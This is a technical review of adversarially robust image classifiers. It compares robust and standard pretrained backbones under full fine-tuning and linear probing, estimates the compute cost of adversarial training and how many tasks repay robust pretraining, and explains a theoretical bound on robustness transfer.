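A robust backbone still has the highest average accuracy under both restricted protocols, but by a much smaller margin. After 5 epochs, the robust ConvNeXt-T with plain adversarial training reached 25.8%, and the standard Swin-B reached 24.2%. In linear probing, the robust DeiT-S reached 30.4%, and the best standard backbone, the transformer EVA02-B, reached 27.0%. The standard networks' average in linear probing probably comes mostly from accuracy on clean images and common corruptions, since Hua and colleagues found that frozen standard backbones have almost no robust accuracy.

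The 5-epoch protocol also allows few weight updates, about 5 on Flowers and 35 on Cars, because each update used a batch of 1,042 images, more than the whole Flowers training set. Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned for five epochs, but on CIFAR-10 that meant processing 250,000 training images, compared with about 35,000 on Cars here. The benchmark covers only the very start of fine-tuning, so its result shouldn't be applied to every five-epoch run.

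### Labels, captions and mixed pretraining

The highest-ranked robust configuration, ConvNeXt-B with TRADES, came ninth. All eight configurations above it used backbones pretrained on more images than ImageNet-1k contains. Among backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1k alone, it has the highest Borda score and the highest average accuracy. Its rank doesn't show whether pretraining on adversarial examples was a poor choice, because no robust backbone in the benchmark was pretrained on the larger datasets.

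The benchmark includes seven versions of ConvNeXt-B and eight of ViT-B, which makes it possible to vary the pretraining while keeping the architecture fixed. These are average accuracies after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning with TRADES:

| Pretraining | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet-22k | 66.0% | 30.7% |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 64.7% | 42.8% |
| CLIP, LAION-Aesthetics | 60.8% | Not tested |
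| Labels, ImageNet-22k then 1k | 56.7% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, labels, ImageNet-1k | 55.4% | 30.9% |
| Labels, ImageNet-1k | 54.7% | 41.7% |
| CLIP, then labels | 48.8% | 50.8% |
| Hidden-patch reconstruction, ImageNet-1k | Not tested | 36.4% |
| DINO, ImageNet-1k | Not tested | 17.8% |

DINO is a self-supervised method that trains a network to give matching outputs for different views of an image, without negatives.

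For ConvNeXt-B, the choice of pretraining images matters much more than whether pretraining is adversarial. Moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-22k adds 11.2 points, while adversarial pretraining on ImageNet-1k adds 0.7, which is within the test sets' sampling error of about a point.

The order is very different for ViT-B. Pretraining on ImageNet-22k is 11 points worse than on ImageNet-1k, and mixed pretraining ranks first instead of last. A larger labeled dataset therefore does not reliably improve results by itself. ConvNeXt-T also does slightly worse with ImageNet-22k alone (50.2%) than with ImageNet-1k (52.0%), although pretraining on both in turn reaches 55.0%.

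CLIP backbones do well here, which seems to conflict with Hua and colleagues, who found CLIP less robust than a standard ImageNet backbone in most of their ViT-B comparisons. The benchmark's researchers point out that earlier work tested CLIP on transformers, while their strongest CLIP results come from ConvNeXt-B. Their tables suggest that the loss matters too. With plain adversarial training, which Hua and colleagues used, the CLIP version of ViT-B averages 28.5%, compared with 37.7% for the version pretrained with labels on ImageNet-1k. With TRADES, CLIP is slightly ahead.

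The loss matters even more for backbones with mixed pretraining. The mixed ViT-B averages 50.8% with TRADES but only 19.4% with plain adversarial training. Other work also suggests that CLIP backbones need a suitable objective. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP on a million captioned web images with CLIP's own contrastive loss. They report better results on 14 datasets than methods that use class labels, although they didn't train the networks on those datasets or compare different backbones.

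EVA02-B has the highest score, by a clear margin, among the backbones pretrained on images alone. It learned to reconstruct hidden parts of ImageNet-22k images and averages 58.7% with TRADES, which places it sixth overall. The two ViT-B versions pretrained without labels on ImageNet-1k score far lower, as the table shows. Self-supervised backbones therefore vary too much to be ranked as one group.

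Averaged by type of pretraining, the Borda scores in the paper's ranking table are about 1,570 for CLIP, 1,420 for labels in two stages, 1,340 for robust pretraining, 1,240 for mixed pretraining, 1,090 for labels on one dataset and 1,010 for images alone. Mixed pretraining is fourth in these averages, but the paper's text puts it second. Robust backbones score higher on average than those pretrained with labels on one dataset, even though the overall winner is in the one-dataset group. The comparison is uneven because the one-dataset group also includes every small network in the benchmark.

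### Pairs matched on architecture and images

A fairer test of adversarial pretraining uses the five architectures with both a robust and a standard version pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Their average accuracies after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning were:

| Architecture | Plain: standard | Plain: robust | TRADES: standard | TRADES: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.0% | 45.9% | 54.7% | 55.4% |
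| ConvNeXt-T | 47.3% | 35.4% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| ViT-B | 37.7% | 25.8% | 41.7% | 30.9% |
| DeiT-S | 28.0% | 37.2% | 22.9% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 26.3% | 39.3% | 29.6% | 32.8% |

The robust backbone is ahead in five of the ten comparisons. On average, it leads by 2.3 points with TRADES and trails by 0.7 with plain adversarial training. Borda scores also split five to five. The matched pairs therefore show no consistent advantage for either kind of backbone on these combined measures. The 10-point gap between the overall winner and the best robust backbone disappears when the architecture and images are the same.

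The largest differences in the table may reflect failed training more than the backbones. In linear probing, the robust ViT-B averaged at most 5.8% accuracy, even on clean images. Hua and colleagues reached 48% robust accuracy on Caltech256 by training only a head on a robust ViT-B, so the low figure here suggests a problem with the settings or the checkpoint.

The standard DeiT-S result looks just as suspicious, because the model averages 22.9% with TRADES while a smaller version of the same architecture averages 37.6%. Without ViT-B and DeiT-S, robust backbones are ahead by an average of 0.3 points with TRADES, and standard ones are ahead by 0.3 with plain adversarial training.

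As in the earlier studies, the pretraining recipes within each pair may also differ in other ways, and three pairs are too few to estimate the average reliably.

Under the restricted protocols, the same matched pairs give different answers depending on the score:

| Protocol | Robust ahead by Borda score | Robust ahead by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full, 50 epochs | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Full, 5 epochs | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
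| Linear probing, 50 epochs | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The Borda score supports the paper's claim that a robust start matters most when fine-tuning is limited and loses its advantage as training continues. Average accuracy doesn't show that pattern between 5 and 50 epochs. Standard backbones may learn clean images faster in the first few updates but remain weak under attack, which would help their average accuracy and hurt their Borda score.

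The researchers recommend linear probing as a low-compute way to predict the results of long fine-tuning, especially with TRADES, because its sum scores correlate better with those results than scores from 5 epochs do. But robust backbones take the top eight places by Borda score in linear probing, and only one of those eight configurations is in the top ten after long fine-tuning. A developer who used the linear probing ranks to choose between robust and standard backbones would favor robust ones too strongly.

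### Returns from larger networks

The paper also suggests that robust pretraining "(may) have limited returns" at larger sizes. It compares the mean Borda scores of the medium networks, with 25 to 30 million weights, and the large ones, with 80 to 90 million:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{large}-\text{medium}}{(\text{large}+\text{medium})/2}$$

The gain is 12% for robust backbones, 43% for backbones pretrained with labels on one dataset, 44% for those pretrained with labels in two stages, and 80% for self-supervised backbones pretrained on images alone. The researchers suggest that robust backbones gain little because they already do well at medium size.

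The 80% figure depends on one network being in the wrong size group. The list of backbones describes the DINO ViT-B as large, but the ranking table counts it as medium, and its low score reduces that group's average. Moving it to the large group lowers the gain to about 43%, the same as for pretraining with labels.

The 12% figure rests on only three medium and two large robust backbones, and the two groups contain different architectures. One of the large backbones is the suspicious ViT-B. From ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, both pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the score rises by 32% for the robust versions and 13% for the standard ones. From DeiT-S to ViT-B, which have similar designs, it falls by 25% for the robust versions and rises by 44% for the standard ones. These results don't establish a general limit on robust pretraining at larger sizes.

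The benchmark includes no robust backbones at the smallest size, 5 to 10 million weights, because none were publicly available. Standard backbones of that size can do surprisingly well. CoaT-tiny, a hybrid pretrained on ImageNet-1k, averaged 52.8% with TRADES, ahead of the larger, robust ConvNeXt-T at 49.0%, but it reached only 20.1% with plain adversarial training. The researchers see adversarial pretraining of small networks as a promising direction.

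### Switching losses between the two stages

The paper also recommends fine-tuning a robust backbone with a different loss from the one used in pretraining. On five of the six datasets, the best configuration with a robust backbone used a different loss. The paper reports a binomial p-value of 0.041, meaning that this many switches would occur about 4% of the time if switching made no difference.

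That value is too low. Each robust backbone appears once with the same loss and once with the other, so a switched configuration should win half the time by chance. The probability of at least five wins in six is then

$$\frac{\binom{6}{5}+\binom{6}{6}}{2^6}=\frac{7}{64}\approx 0.11,$$

which falls short of the usual threshold of 0.05. The reported value matches a chance of 0.4 per dataset, for which the paper gives no reason. The same backbones also compete on all six datasets, so the six results are not independent.

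Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that TRADES generally works better than plain adversarial training. All five robust backbones were pretrained with plain adversarial training, so "switching" always means using TRADES. TRADES has a higher Borda score than plain adversarial training for four of the five robust backbones and for 27 of the 35 standard ones, which had no earlier adversarial loss to switch from. TRADES therefore scores higher about as often without a switch as with one. Separating the two explanations would require robust backbones pretrained with TRADES.

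### Why other studies found a larger advantage

The benchmark's results conflict with those of Hua and colleagues only for full fine-tuning, where Hua and colleagues found that robust backbones led by 1 to 14 points. Their strongest evidence that a robust backbone is necessary came from linear probing and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. In linear probing, the benchmark's top configurations also use robust backbones, and it didn't test parameter-efficient methods such as adapters or LoRA.

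The length of fine-tuning can't explain that conflict. Hua and colleagues trained for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 40 on Caltech256, which meant training on more images than 50 epochs on any of the benchmark's datasets. If longer training were enough to remove the advantage of a robust start, the advantage should have disappeared in their experiments too.

The perturbation budget is a more likely cause, but it isn't the whole explanation either. Hua and colleagues trained at 8/255, while the benchmark used 4/255, and Ngnawé and colleagues found that standard backbones fail more often at the larger budget. But they also found that at 4/255, with 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, robust backbones still scored 6 to 30 points higher than standard ones pretrained with labels, even when a gradual schedule helped the standard ones.

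Tuning may have helped standard backbones in the benchmark. Its researchers tuned each configuration separately for up to 140 minutes. Ngnawé and colleagues allowed 30 minutes, and Hua and colleagues may have reused settings chosen for robust backbones. Separate learning rates for the backbone and head could also help, because a low rate in the backbone limits the damage from a randomly initialized head. The benchmark doesn't test this directly, and some of its results suggest that tuning still failed for certain networks.

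The choice of loss has a less predictable effect. TRADES includes a term for clean images, which could let a standard backbone keep learning the task when its predictions under attack carry little information. This may explain the large improvement in the CLIP and mixed versions of ViT-B. In the matched pairs, though, TRADES helped robust backbones slightly more than standard ones, so the loss doesn't explain why robust backbones had no advantage.

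Pretraining data accounts for much of the gap at the top of the benchmark, but Hua and colleagues used ImageNet-1k for both kinds of backbone. Their results should therefore be compared with the benchmark's matched pairs, not with its winner. ViT-B is the only architecture in both their experiments and those pairs, and the benchmark's robust ViT-B may not have trained properly.

Averaging accuracy over the benchmark's five conditions could hide a considerable difference in robust accuracy. Hua and colleagues and Ngnawé and colleagues report accuracy under per-pixel attacks, one of the five conditions. In Ngnawé and colleagues' experiments at 4/255, the robust ConvNeXt-B beat the standard one pretrained with labels by 24 points on Aircraft and 11 on Cars. If the other four conditions were equal, an average lead of 17.5 points under this attack would raise the benchmark's average accuracy by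 only 3.5 points, which a small disadvantage on clean images and corruptions could cancel.

Combined scores are an especially weak guide for robust backbones. The researchers measured how similarly configurations rank under the five conditions, using the average absolute rank correlation between conditions. It was 0.71 for robust backbones, the lowest of the six types of pretraining, and 0.85 for labels in two stages, the highest. A robust backbone that does well under one condition is therefore less certain to do well under another.

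The paper's tables give only combined scores, but its public repository contains the separate accuracies. Comparing the matched pairs under per-pixel attacks alone would show whether the advantage that the other studies found for robust backbones is absent from the benchmark or only hidden by averaging.

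## What each starting point costs

In the forty-backbone benchmark, robust and standard versions of the same architecture often reached similar average accuracy after long fine-tuning. In such cases the better starting point is the one that needs less compute, but which one that is depends on whether a developer counts pretraining as well as fine-tuning. The compute saved on one target task can be tiny compared with the compute used for pretraining.

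### Counting passes through the network

Each PGD step takes one forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes one more. With $K$ attack steps, adversarial training therefore needs about $K+1$ passes where ordinary training needs one, and a full run costs

$$C = N \times E \times (K+1)$$

passes, for $N$ images and $E$ epochs. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, use the same count, per image, to compare training recipes. With ten attack steps, adversarial training costs about 11 times as much as ordinary training of the same length.

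The pass count is approximate, partly because TRADES adds some computation for the unperturbed image. Networks also differ, and one pass through ConvNeXt-B takes about 3.4 times as much arithmetic as one through ConvNeXt-T. Passes can be meaningfully added or compared only when the architecture and image size are the same.

Freezing the backbone saves little compute. The attack still has to run through the whole network $K$ times, so freezing can only reduce the compute for the last of the $K+1$ passes. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, 50 epochs of linear probing with ten attack steps therefore take roughly 90% as much compute as 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, while 5 epochs of full fine-tuning take 10%. This weakens the paper's case for linear probing as a low-compute way to predict the results of long fine-tuning.

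### Epochs, target cost and total cost

The number of epochs to convergence measures how quickly a network learns, but not how much compute its training takes. An epoch on ImageNet has about 185 times as many images as an epoch on the benchmark's version of Stanford Cars. Fast convergence also saves compute only if training stops early. In the self-supervised grid of Chen and colleagues, pretrained networks reached their reported checkpoints after about 50 epochs and the network trained from scratch after 99, but every run lasted 100 epochs.

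The formula gives the compute for one training run on the target task. If the developer has to tune the settings, the target compute is that amount multiplied by the number of runs. Total compute also includes pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues cut the target compute by a factor of 20 by fine-tuning for 5 epochs instead of training from scratch for 100, but that factor excludes the earlier adversarial training on more than a million ImageNet photographs.

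### How many tasks repay robust pretraining

Suppose a developer can pretrain a backbone either way, on the same $N_p$ images for the same $E_p$ epochs. Standard pretraining costs $N_pE_p$ passes and robust pretraining costs $N_pE_p(K_p+1)$, so the extra cost is $N_pE_pK_p$. Suppose also that the robust backbone needs only $E_r$ epochs on a target task of $N_t$ images, while the standard one needs $E_s$. The number of tasks that repay the extra cost is then

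$$n = \frac{N_p\,E_p\,K_p}{N_t\,(E_s-E_r)\,(K_t+1)}$$

Robust pretraining on ImageNet, with 1.28 million images, 100 epochs and three attack steps, takes 384 million more passes than standard pretraining. On the target task, with the 8,144 training images of the full Stanford Cars dataset and ten attack steps, cutting adversarial training from 50 epochs to 5 saves $8{,}144 \times 45 \times 11$, or about 4 million passes. It takes about 95 such tasks to offset the extra pretraining passes.

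The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions. The table changes one at a time and treats all passes as equally expensive:

| Changed assumption | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| The target task has 50,000 images | 16 |
| Each task needs ten runs for tuning, all equally shortened | 10 |
| The robust start saves 25 epochs instead of 45 | 171 |
| The robust start saves 2 epochs | 2,100 |
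| The standard backbone is a free download | 127 |

The fifth row is plausible, since robust backbones in Chen and colleagues' grid reached their checkpoints only about two epochs sooner than standard ones, on average. The last row includes the whole robust pretraining run, 512 million passes, in the developer's compute. The same figure applies to a developer who would otherwise train each task from scratch for 50 epochs.

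These figures assume that the shorter run ends at the same accuracy. That is optimistic for a cut from 50 epochs to 5, since the best average accuracy in the forty-backbone benchmark was 66.0% after 50 epochs and 25.8% after 5. If the robust start needs as many epochs as the standard one but ends with higher robust accuracy, as in most of Ngnawé and colleagues' experiments, the developer gains accuracy but saves no computation. The extra passes spent on robust pretraining are then never recovered, however many tasks use the backbone.

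### What public robust backbones cost to train

A developer who downloads a robust backbone uses no compute to pretrain it, so the numerator of the break-even formula is zero and any saving counts from the first task. Someone else still had to do the pretraining, and the compute it takes has increased. The passes below are calculated from the epochs and attack steps that Singh and colleagues list for robust ImageNet networks. The robust accuracies are for AutoAttack at 4/255. ARES is the public collection from which Ngnawé and colleagues took their robust backbones.

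| Network | Epochs | Attack steps | Passes per image | Total passes | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from 2020 | 100 | 3 | 400 | 0.51 billion | 33.2% |
| Swin-B, from 2022 | 90 | 3 | 360 | 0.46 billion | 48.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, Singh and colleagues | 50 | 2 | 150 | 0.19 billion | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B with a modified first layer, Singh and colleagues | 250 | 3 | 1,000 | 1.28 billion | 56.3% |
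| ConvNeXt-B, ARES | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 1.54 billion | 55.8% |
| Swin-B, ARES | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 1.54 billion | 56.2% |

With the ARES recipe in place of the 100-epoch one, robust pretraining takes 1.15 billion more passes than standard pretraining of the same length, and the worked example breaks even after about 286 tasks. The 50-epoch ConvNeXt-B uses compute much more efficiently, scoring two points below the best network in the table with less than a sixth of the passes. Its adversarial stage began from a standard ImageNet network, so a developer who already has such a network can make it robust with 192 million passes, which lowers the break-even point in the example to about 48 tasks.

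Processor time is harder to estimate. Singh and colleagues report about 20,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, but this total covers every experiment in their paper. The longest fine-tuning runs by Ngnawé and colleagues took about an hour on four H100 processors, or about four processor-hours.

A robust checkpoint can also save computation when the developer wants a larger perturbation budget on the same dataset. Singh and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet at 4/255 and trained them for 25 more epochs at 8/255. Their ConvNeXt-B with the modified first layer reached 33.2% robust accuracy at 8/255. An earlier transformer of similar size, trained from scratch for 110 epochs at 8/255, had reached 28.7%. The architectures and recipes differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting from a robust checkpoint.

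### Brief adversarial fine-tuning of a standard network

Starting adversarial training from a standard network takes less compute because it skips robust pretraining. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, tried this with only ten epochs of adversarial training. They attributed robust overfitting partly to the learning rate, because long stretches at one rate give the network time to fit the neighborhood of every training image. Their schedule starts with a small rate to preserve what the network has already learned, raises it over a few epochs, and then lowers it quickly.

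In each of their experiments, the standard network had already learned the target dataset itself. The architectures were a Wide ResNet 28-10 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, although the scratch baseline for CIFAR-10 is a slightly deeper Wide ResNet. Robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD:

| Target and budget | Start of adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
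| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Random weights | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard network | 88.2% | 51.7% | 486 minutes |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Random weights | 62% | 20.5% | About 5,000 minutes |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Standard network | 68.2% | 23.3% | 486 minutes |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Random weights | 68.0% | 45.0% | About 280 hours |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Standard network | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 hours |

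Jeddi and colleagues describe this as an eight- to tenfold reduction in computation, which is fair for the adversarial stage but apparently not for the total. Their CIFAR-100 table lists about 750 minutes for ordinary training of the same Wide ResNet and only 486 for their method, so the 486 minutes cannot include ordinary training. Someone without a pretrained model would need roughly 1,240 minutes, a fourfold saving over 5,000 minutes. On ImageNet they used a public ResNet-50, so the saving is almost ninefold for them and for anyone else who downloads one.

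The accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 looks more impressive than it is because it is measured against 45.8%, the same weak baseline that made adversarial pretraining look better in 2019. Brief fine-tuning is six points worse than the early-stopped Wide ResNet 28-10 of Rice and colleagues. On ImageNet it lost two points of robust accuracy, at half the usual perturbation budget. Another fast method from the same table reached 43.5% in 12 hours from random weights, though with only 61.0% clean accuracy. The paper has no AutoAttack results. Its evidence supports well the claim that ten epochs can make a standard network moderately robust, but it is weak evidence that ten epochs are enough for the best robustness.

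Starting from a better standard network helped considerably on ImageNet. When Jeddi and colleagues replaced the standard ResNet-50 with one pretrained on about a billion weakly labeled images, the same 32 hours of adversarial training gave 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy. Adversarial training on all those images would have taken far more compute.

### Vision transformers

A standard pretrained start appears to matter more for transformers. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 from random weights and from standard ImageNet backbones. They trained for 40 epochs, with ten attack steps at 8/255. The pretrained networks scored about 16 points higher under AutoAttack. With the default recipe, the ImageNet-1k start reached 48.3% robust and 85.5% clean accuracy.

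Training on the target task took 22 million passes from either the standard backbone or random weights, so here the standard backbone improved accuracy but did not reduce target-task compute. The accuracy gap came from underfitting, the opposite of robust overfitting. Starting from random weights, ViT-B resisted attacks on only about 30% of its own *training* images.

Mo and colleagues conclude that standard pretraining is necessary for transformers to fit the training data, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. A network that underfits without pretraining may just need more epochs or a different optimizer, and their test of longer training (80 epochs, which brought no benefit) used their default setup with pretrained backbones. Other training settings, such as gradient clipping, mattered just as much. Without clipping, even the pretrained ViT-B ended at 10% accuracy on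 CIFAR-10, the same as random guessing.

They also trained on ImageNet itself, for ten epochs with five attack steps at 4/255, or 60 passes per image. Swin-B reached 37.9% under AutoAttack, and 38.6% with a warm-up that weakens the attacks in early epochs. The warm-up result was slightly better than the 38.1% of a Wide ResNet-50-2 trained with 400 passes per image. But such short adversarial training gives up a lot of robustness, since the other Swin-B networks in the table of public backbones reached 48.1% with 360 passes and 56.2% with 1,200.

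### A standard start on ImageNet

Singh and colleagues give the cleanest comparison between random weights and a standard start, because both use the same images. They took networks with ordinary training on ImageNet-1k and then trained them adversarially on ImageNet-1k. Training lasted 50 epochs from either start, with two attack steps at 4/255. Some versions have a "convolutional stem", a few convolutional layers that replace the usual first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches. These are the results under AutoAttack, as clean / robust accuracy:

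| Architecture | Random weights | Standard start | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0% / 37.1% | 69.4% / 41.6% | 4.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 64.2% / 37.6% | 69.1% / 42.2% | 4.6 |
| ViT-S | 61.5% / 31.8% | 66.8% / 39.1% | 7.3 |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 62.8% / 34.4% | 71.2% / 44.3% | 9.9 |

Two other architectures gained 7.2 and 8.3 points. Extra photographs can't explain these gains, because none were used. Extra computation might explain part of them, because the standard networks had already completed a full course of ordinary training. Singh and colleagues extended training to 300 epochs only for networks with a standard start, so it is unclear how much of the gap a longer run from random weights would close.

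Starting from a standard backbone also made heavy data augmentation usable. This augmentation, which mixes, recolors and partly erases the training images, made a ConvNeXt fail when adversarial training began from random weights. With a standard start, it worked from the first epoch and raised the plain ConvNeXt-T from 41.6% to 46.5%. An earlier recipe for the same architecture reached 44.4% with 220 passes per image, while this one needed 150.

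With a convolutional stem and a one-step attack, adversarial training needed fewer passes, 100 per image, and reached 46.4%. No public standard networks with this stem existed, so Singh and colleagues first had to run 100 epochs of ordinary training, starting from downloaded weights for the other layers. That adds another 100 passes per image and uses up most of the saving over the earlier recipe.

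Pretraining on more images did not help in these longer runs. Starting from networks also pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k changed robust accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.2 points. Mo and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10. These results seem to conflict with those of Jeddi and colleagues, who gained 7.5 points from a billion images. Their dataset was far larger, and their ten epochs at a small budget probably left more of the original network intact than 50 or 300 epochs at twice that budget, but no experiment has separated these explanations.

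### Why the standard start succeeds on larger datasets

These results seem inconsistent with the failures on Aircraft and Cars. Singh and colleagues point out that adversarial training on ImageNet is a hard optimization problem in which runs can fail completely, and that a low loss on clean images helps early in training. In their experiments and those of Jeddi and colleagues, the whole standard network, including the head, had already been trained on the target classes, so the clean loss started low.

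A trained head can't be the whole explanation, though. In the ablations of Ngnawé and colleagues, Swin-B collapsed on Cars when training switched abruptly to adversarial examples, even though its head was no longer random by then. Starting adversarial training from a finished ImageNet classifier involves the same kind of switch, yet it works.

The amount of training after the switch is a likely reason. On Cars, the 38 epochs after the switch covered about 263,000 images, or a fifth of one ImageNet epoch, while a run of 50 ImageNet epochs covers 64 million. Swin-B needed 25 epochs before it began to learn Cars at a fixed 4/255, equivalent to less than a seventh of an ImageNet epoch. A network might have a similar delay on ImageNet and still have ample time to recover. Singh and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten epochs, which may have made the switch less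 disruptive.

A standard backbone can work on a small dataset. Mo and colleagues got 64.2% robust accuracy at 8/255 from a standard ViT-B on Imagenette, which has at most about 13,000 training images. But Imagenette's ten classes are easy to tell apart and come from ImageNet, so the backbone had already learned them. Standard backbones seem to do poorly when the new task has both little training data and unfamiliar classes.

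For such tasks, the gradual schedule that prevents many of the failures can also take slightly less compute than a fixed budget. It sets $\varepsilon = 0$ for 12 of the 50 epochs, so an attack cannot change the images in those epochs. If the program skips the attack there, then with $K = 7$ it needs $12 + 38 \times 8 = 316$ passes per image instead of $50 \times 8 = 400$, a reduction of 21%. A program that runs the attack anyway and projects every perturbation back to zero saves no compute. For the longest runs that Ngnawé and colleagues report, 21% is about 50 minutes of processor time.

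## Which stage the robustness comes from

Robust pretraining is worth doing only if something the network learned from it still helps after adversarial training on the target task. Researchers have measured this in three ways, which can give opposite results even for the same backbone.

### Three measures that disagree

The Rotation backbone of Chen and colleagues, which they pretrained adversarially to recognize rotation angles, is a good example. Their CIFAR-10 results give one value for each measure:

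| Measure | How to obtain it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving robustness | R(robust, standard), with every weight trainable | 0.00% |
| Frozen-backbone robustness | Freeze the robust backbone and adversarially train the layers after it | 45.10% |
| Gain over standard | R(robust, adversarial) − R(standard, adversarial) | 50.40% − 50.95% = −0.55 points |

How much pretraining contributed depends on the measure. Judged by surviving robustness, it contributed nothing. Judged by frozen-backbone robustness, which is 89% of the final 50.40%, it contributed nearly everything. Starting from the robust backbone rather than the standard one lowers robustness by about half a point, which could be chance.

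Each measure captures the effect of a different change to the procedure. A surviving robustness of zero means ordinary training on the target task removes the backbone's robustness. It doesn't mean the backbone had none before, or that adversarial training would also have removed it. A gain over standard near zero means the standard backbone worked just as well as a starting point, perhaps because both networks learned the same things from target training.

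The frozen-backbone result is the easiest of the three to misread because its 45.10% robustness came partly from the target stage, where the fourth block and head were also trained adversarially. The grid has no run with frozen standard blocks, so the size of that contribution is unknown.

### The split on Caltech256

Hua and colleagues tried to divide the final robustness between the two stages. They fine-tuned each robust backbone twice, once on unperturbed images and once adversarially. They counted whatever robust accuracy remained after standard fine-tuning as inherited from pretraining, and credited the rest to adversarial fine-tuning:

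$$\text{share from adversarial fine-tuning} = \frac{R(\text{robust},\text{adv})-R(\text{robust},\text{std})}{R(\text{robust},\text{adv})}$$

For Swin-B on Caltech256, they report a share of 99% for full fine-tuning, 78% for prompt tuning and 13% for linear probing. The table below adds the other methods and the result of adversarial fine-tuning from a standard backbone. The last two columns show how much of the final robust accuracy disappears when one stage becomes an ordinary one:

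| Method | Robust start, standard training | Standard start, adversarial training | Robust start, adversarial training | Lost without adversarial fine-tuning | Lost without robust pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.16% | 34.77% | 49.13% | 99.7% | 29.2% |
| Adapters | 3.90% | 10.27% | 52.73% | 92.6% | 80.5% |
| LoRA | 1.49% | 0.28% | 50.25% | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| Bias tuning | 0.79% | 1.44% | 52.43% | 98.5% | 97.3% |
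| Prompt tuning | 11.50% | 18.36% | 53.07% | 78.3% | 65.4% |
| Linear probing | 47.10% | 0.60% | 54.47% | 13.5% | 98.9% |

The 99% for full fine-tuning measures only the effect of skipping adversarial fine-tuning, because both terms of the subtraction come from a robust start. It doesn't show that robust pretraining hardly matters. Skipping robust pretraining lowers robustness by 14.4 points with full fine-tuning and by 34.7 points with prompt tuning, although Hua and colleagues credit 78% of prompt tuning's robustness to the later stage.

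The last two columns add up to more than 100% in every row, and to 196% for LoRA and bias tuning. If the two stages contributed separately, the sum would be about 100%, since a network with no adversarial training at either stage has almost no robustness. Most of the robustness therefore depends on having both stages, and it can't be correctly divided into a percentage for each. The sums for LoRA and bias tuning are inflated because the standard backbones failed to learn the task at all with those methods.

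The split also depends on the task and the architecture. With linear probing of Swin-B, adversarial training supplied 41% of the final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13% on Caltech256. With full fine-tuning of ViT-B on Caltech256, it supplied 83%, because that network kept only 6.4% robust accuracy after standard training.

Hua and colleagues suggest that linear probing inherits more robustness when the frozen features suit the new task. They measured the clean accuracy of standard linear probing relative to standard full fine-tuning, and the robust accuracy of adversarial linear probing relative to adversarial full fine-tuning. Across 51 networks and five datasets, the two relative scores had a correlation of 0.90. This evidence is weaker than the number of points implies, because each point pairs one group of settings for linear probing with one for full fine-tuning, so the same results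 count several times. On CIFAR-10, for example, six groups of settings for linear probing and five for full fine-tuning produced 30 points.

### A bound for frozen backbones

There is a mathematical reason why a linear head can inherit so much. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, consider a classifier $f(x)=Wg(x)$, where $g$ is the backbone and each row $W_j$ of the matrix $W$ computes the score of one class. They measure how far an attack can move the features, on average over $n$ images, and call this the adversarial sensitivity:

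$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

If an attack moves the features of an image by a vector $v$, the score of class $j$ changes by $W_j\cdot v$, which is at most $\|W_j\|_2\|v\|_2$. The cross-entropy loss depends on the gaps between the correct class's score and the others. An attack can lower one score while raising another, so the loss rises by at most twice the largest change in any score. Averaging over the images gives

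$$\text{adversarial loss}-\text{clean loss}\;\le\;2\,\max_j\|W_j\|_2\; S .$$

The same argument works for any loss that changes by at most a constant $C$ times the change in the scores, with $C$ in place of 2 and a matching measure of the size of $W$. To extend the result from these $n$ images to the whole population, Nern and colleagues add a term for sampling error,

$$C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}},$$

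and the bound then holds with probability at least $1-\rho$. This version also assumes that the loss always lies between 0 and $C_2$, that the images are independent draws, and that the classifier does not depend on them. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 1.4% of $C_2$.

The bound holds in practice but is loose. For a linear head trained for CIFAR-10 on a robust CIFAR-100 backbone, $S$ was 0.98 and the largest row of $W$ had length 4.4, so the loss could rise by up to 8.6, but it rose by 0.74. Penalizing large weights in the head reduced the row length to 2.1 and the rise to 0.46, as expected from the formula.

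A second theorem covers individual images. The prediction $y$ for an image cannot change if

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\;\le\;\min_{j\ne y}\frac{|f(x)_y-f(x)_j|}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

for every permitted $\delta$. In the same experiment, 13.4% of the test images met this condition and all of them withstood the attack. Overall robust accuracy was 42.2%, so most of the robust images were robust without the theorem's guarantee.

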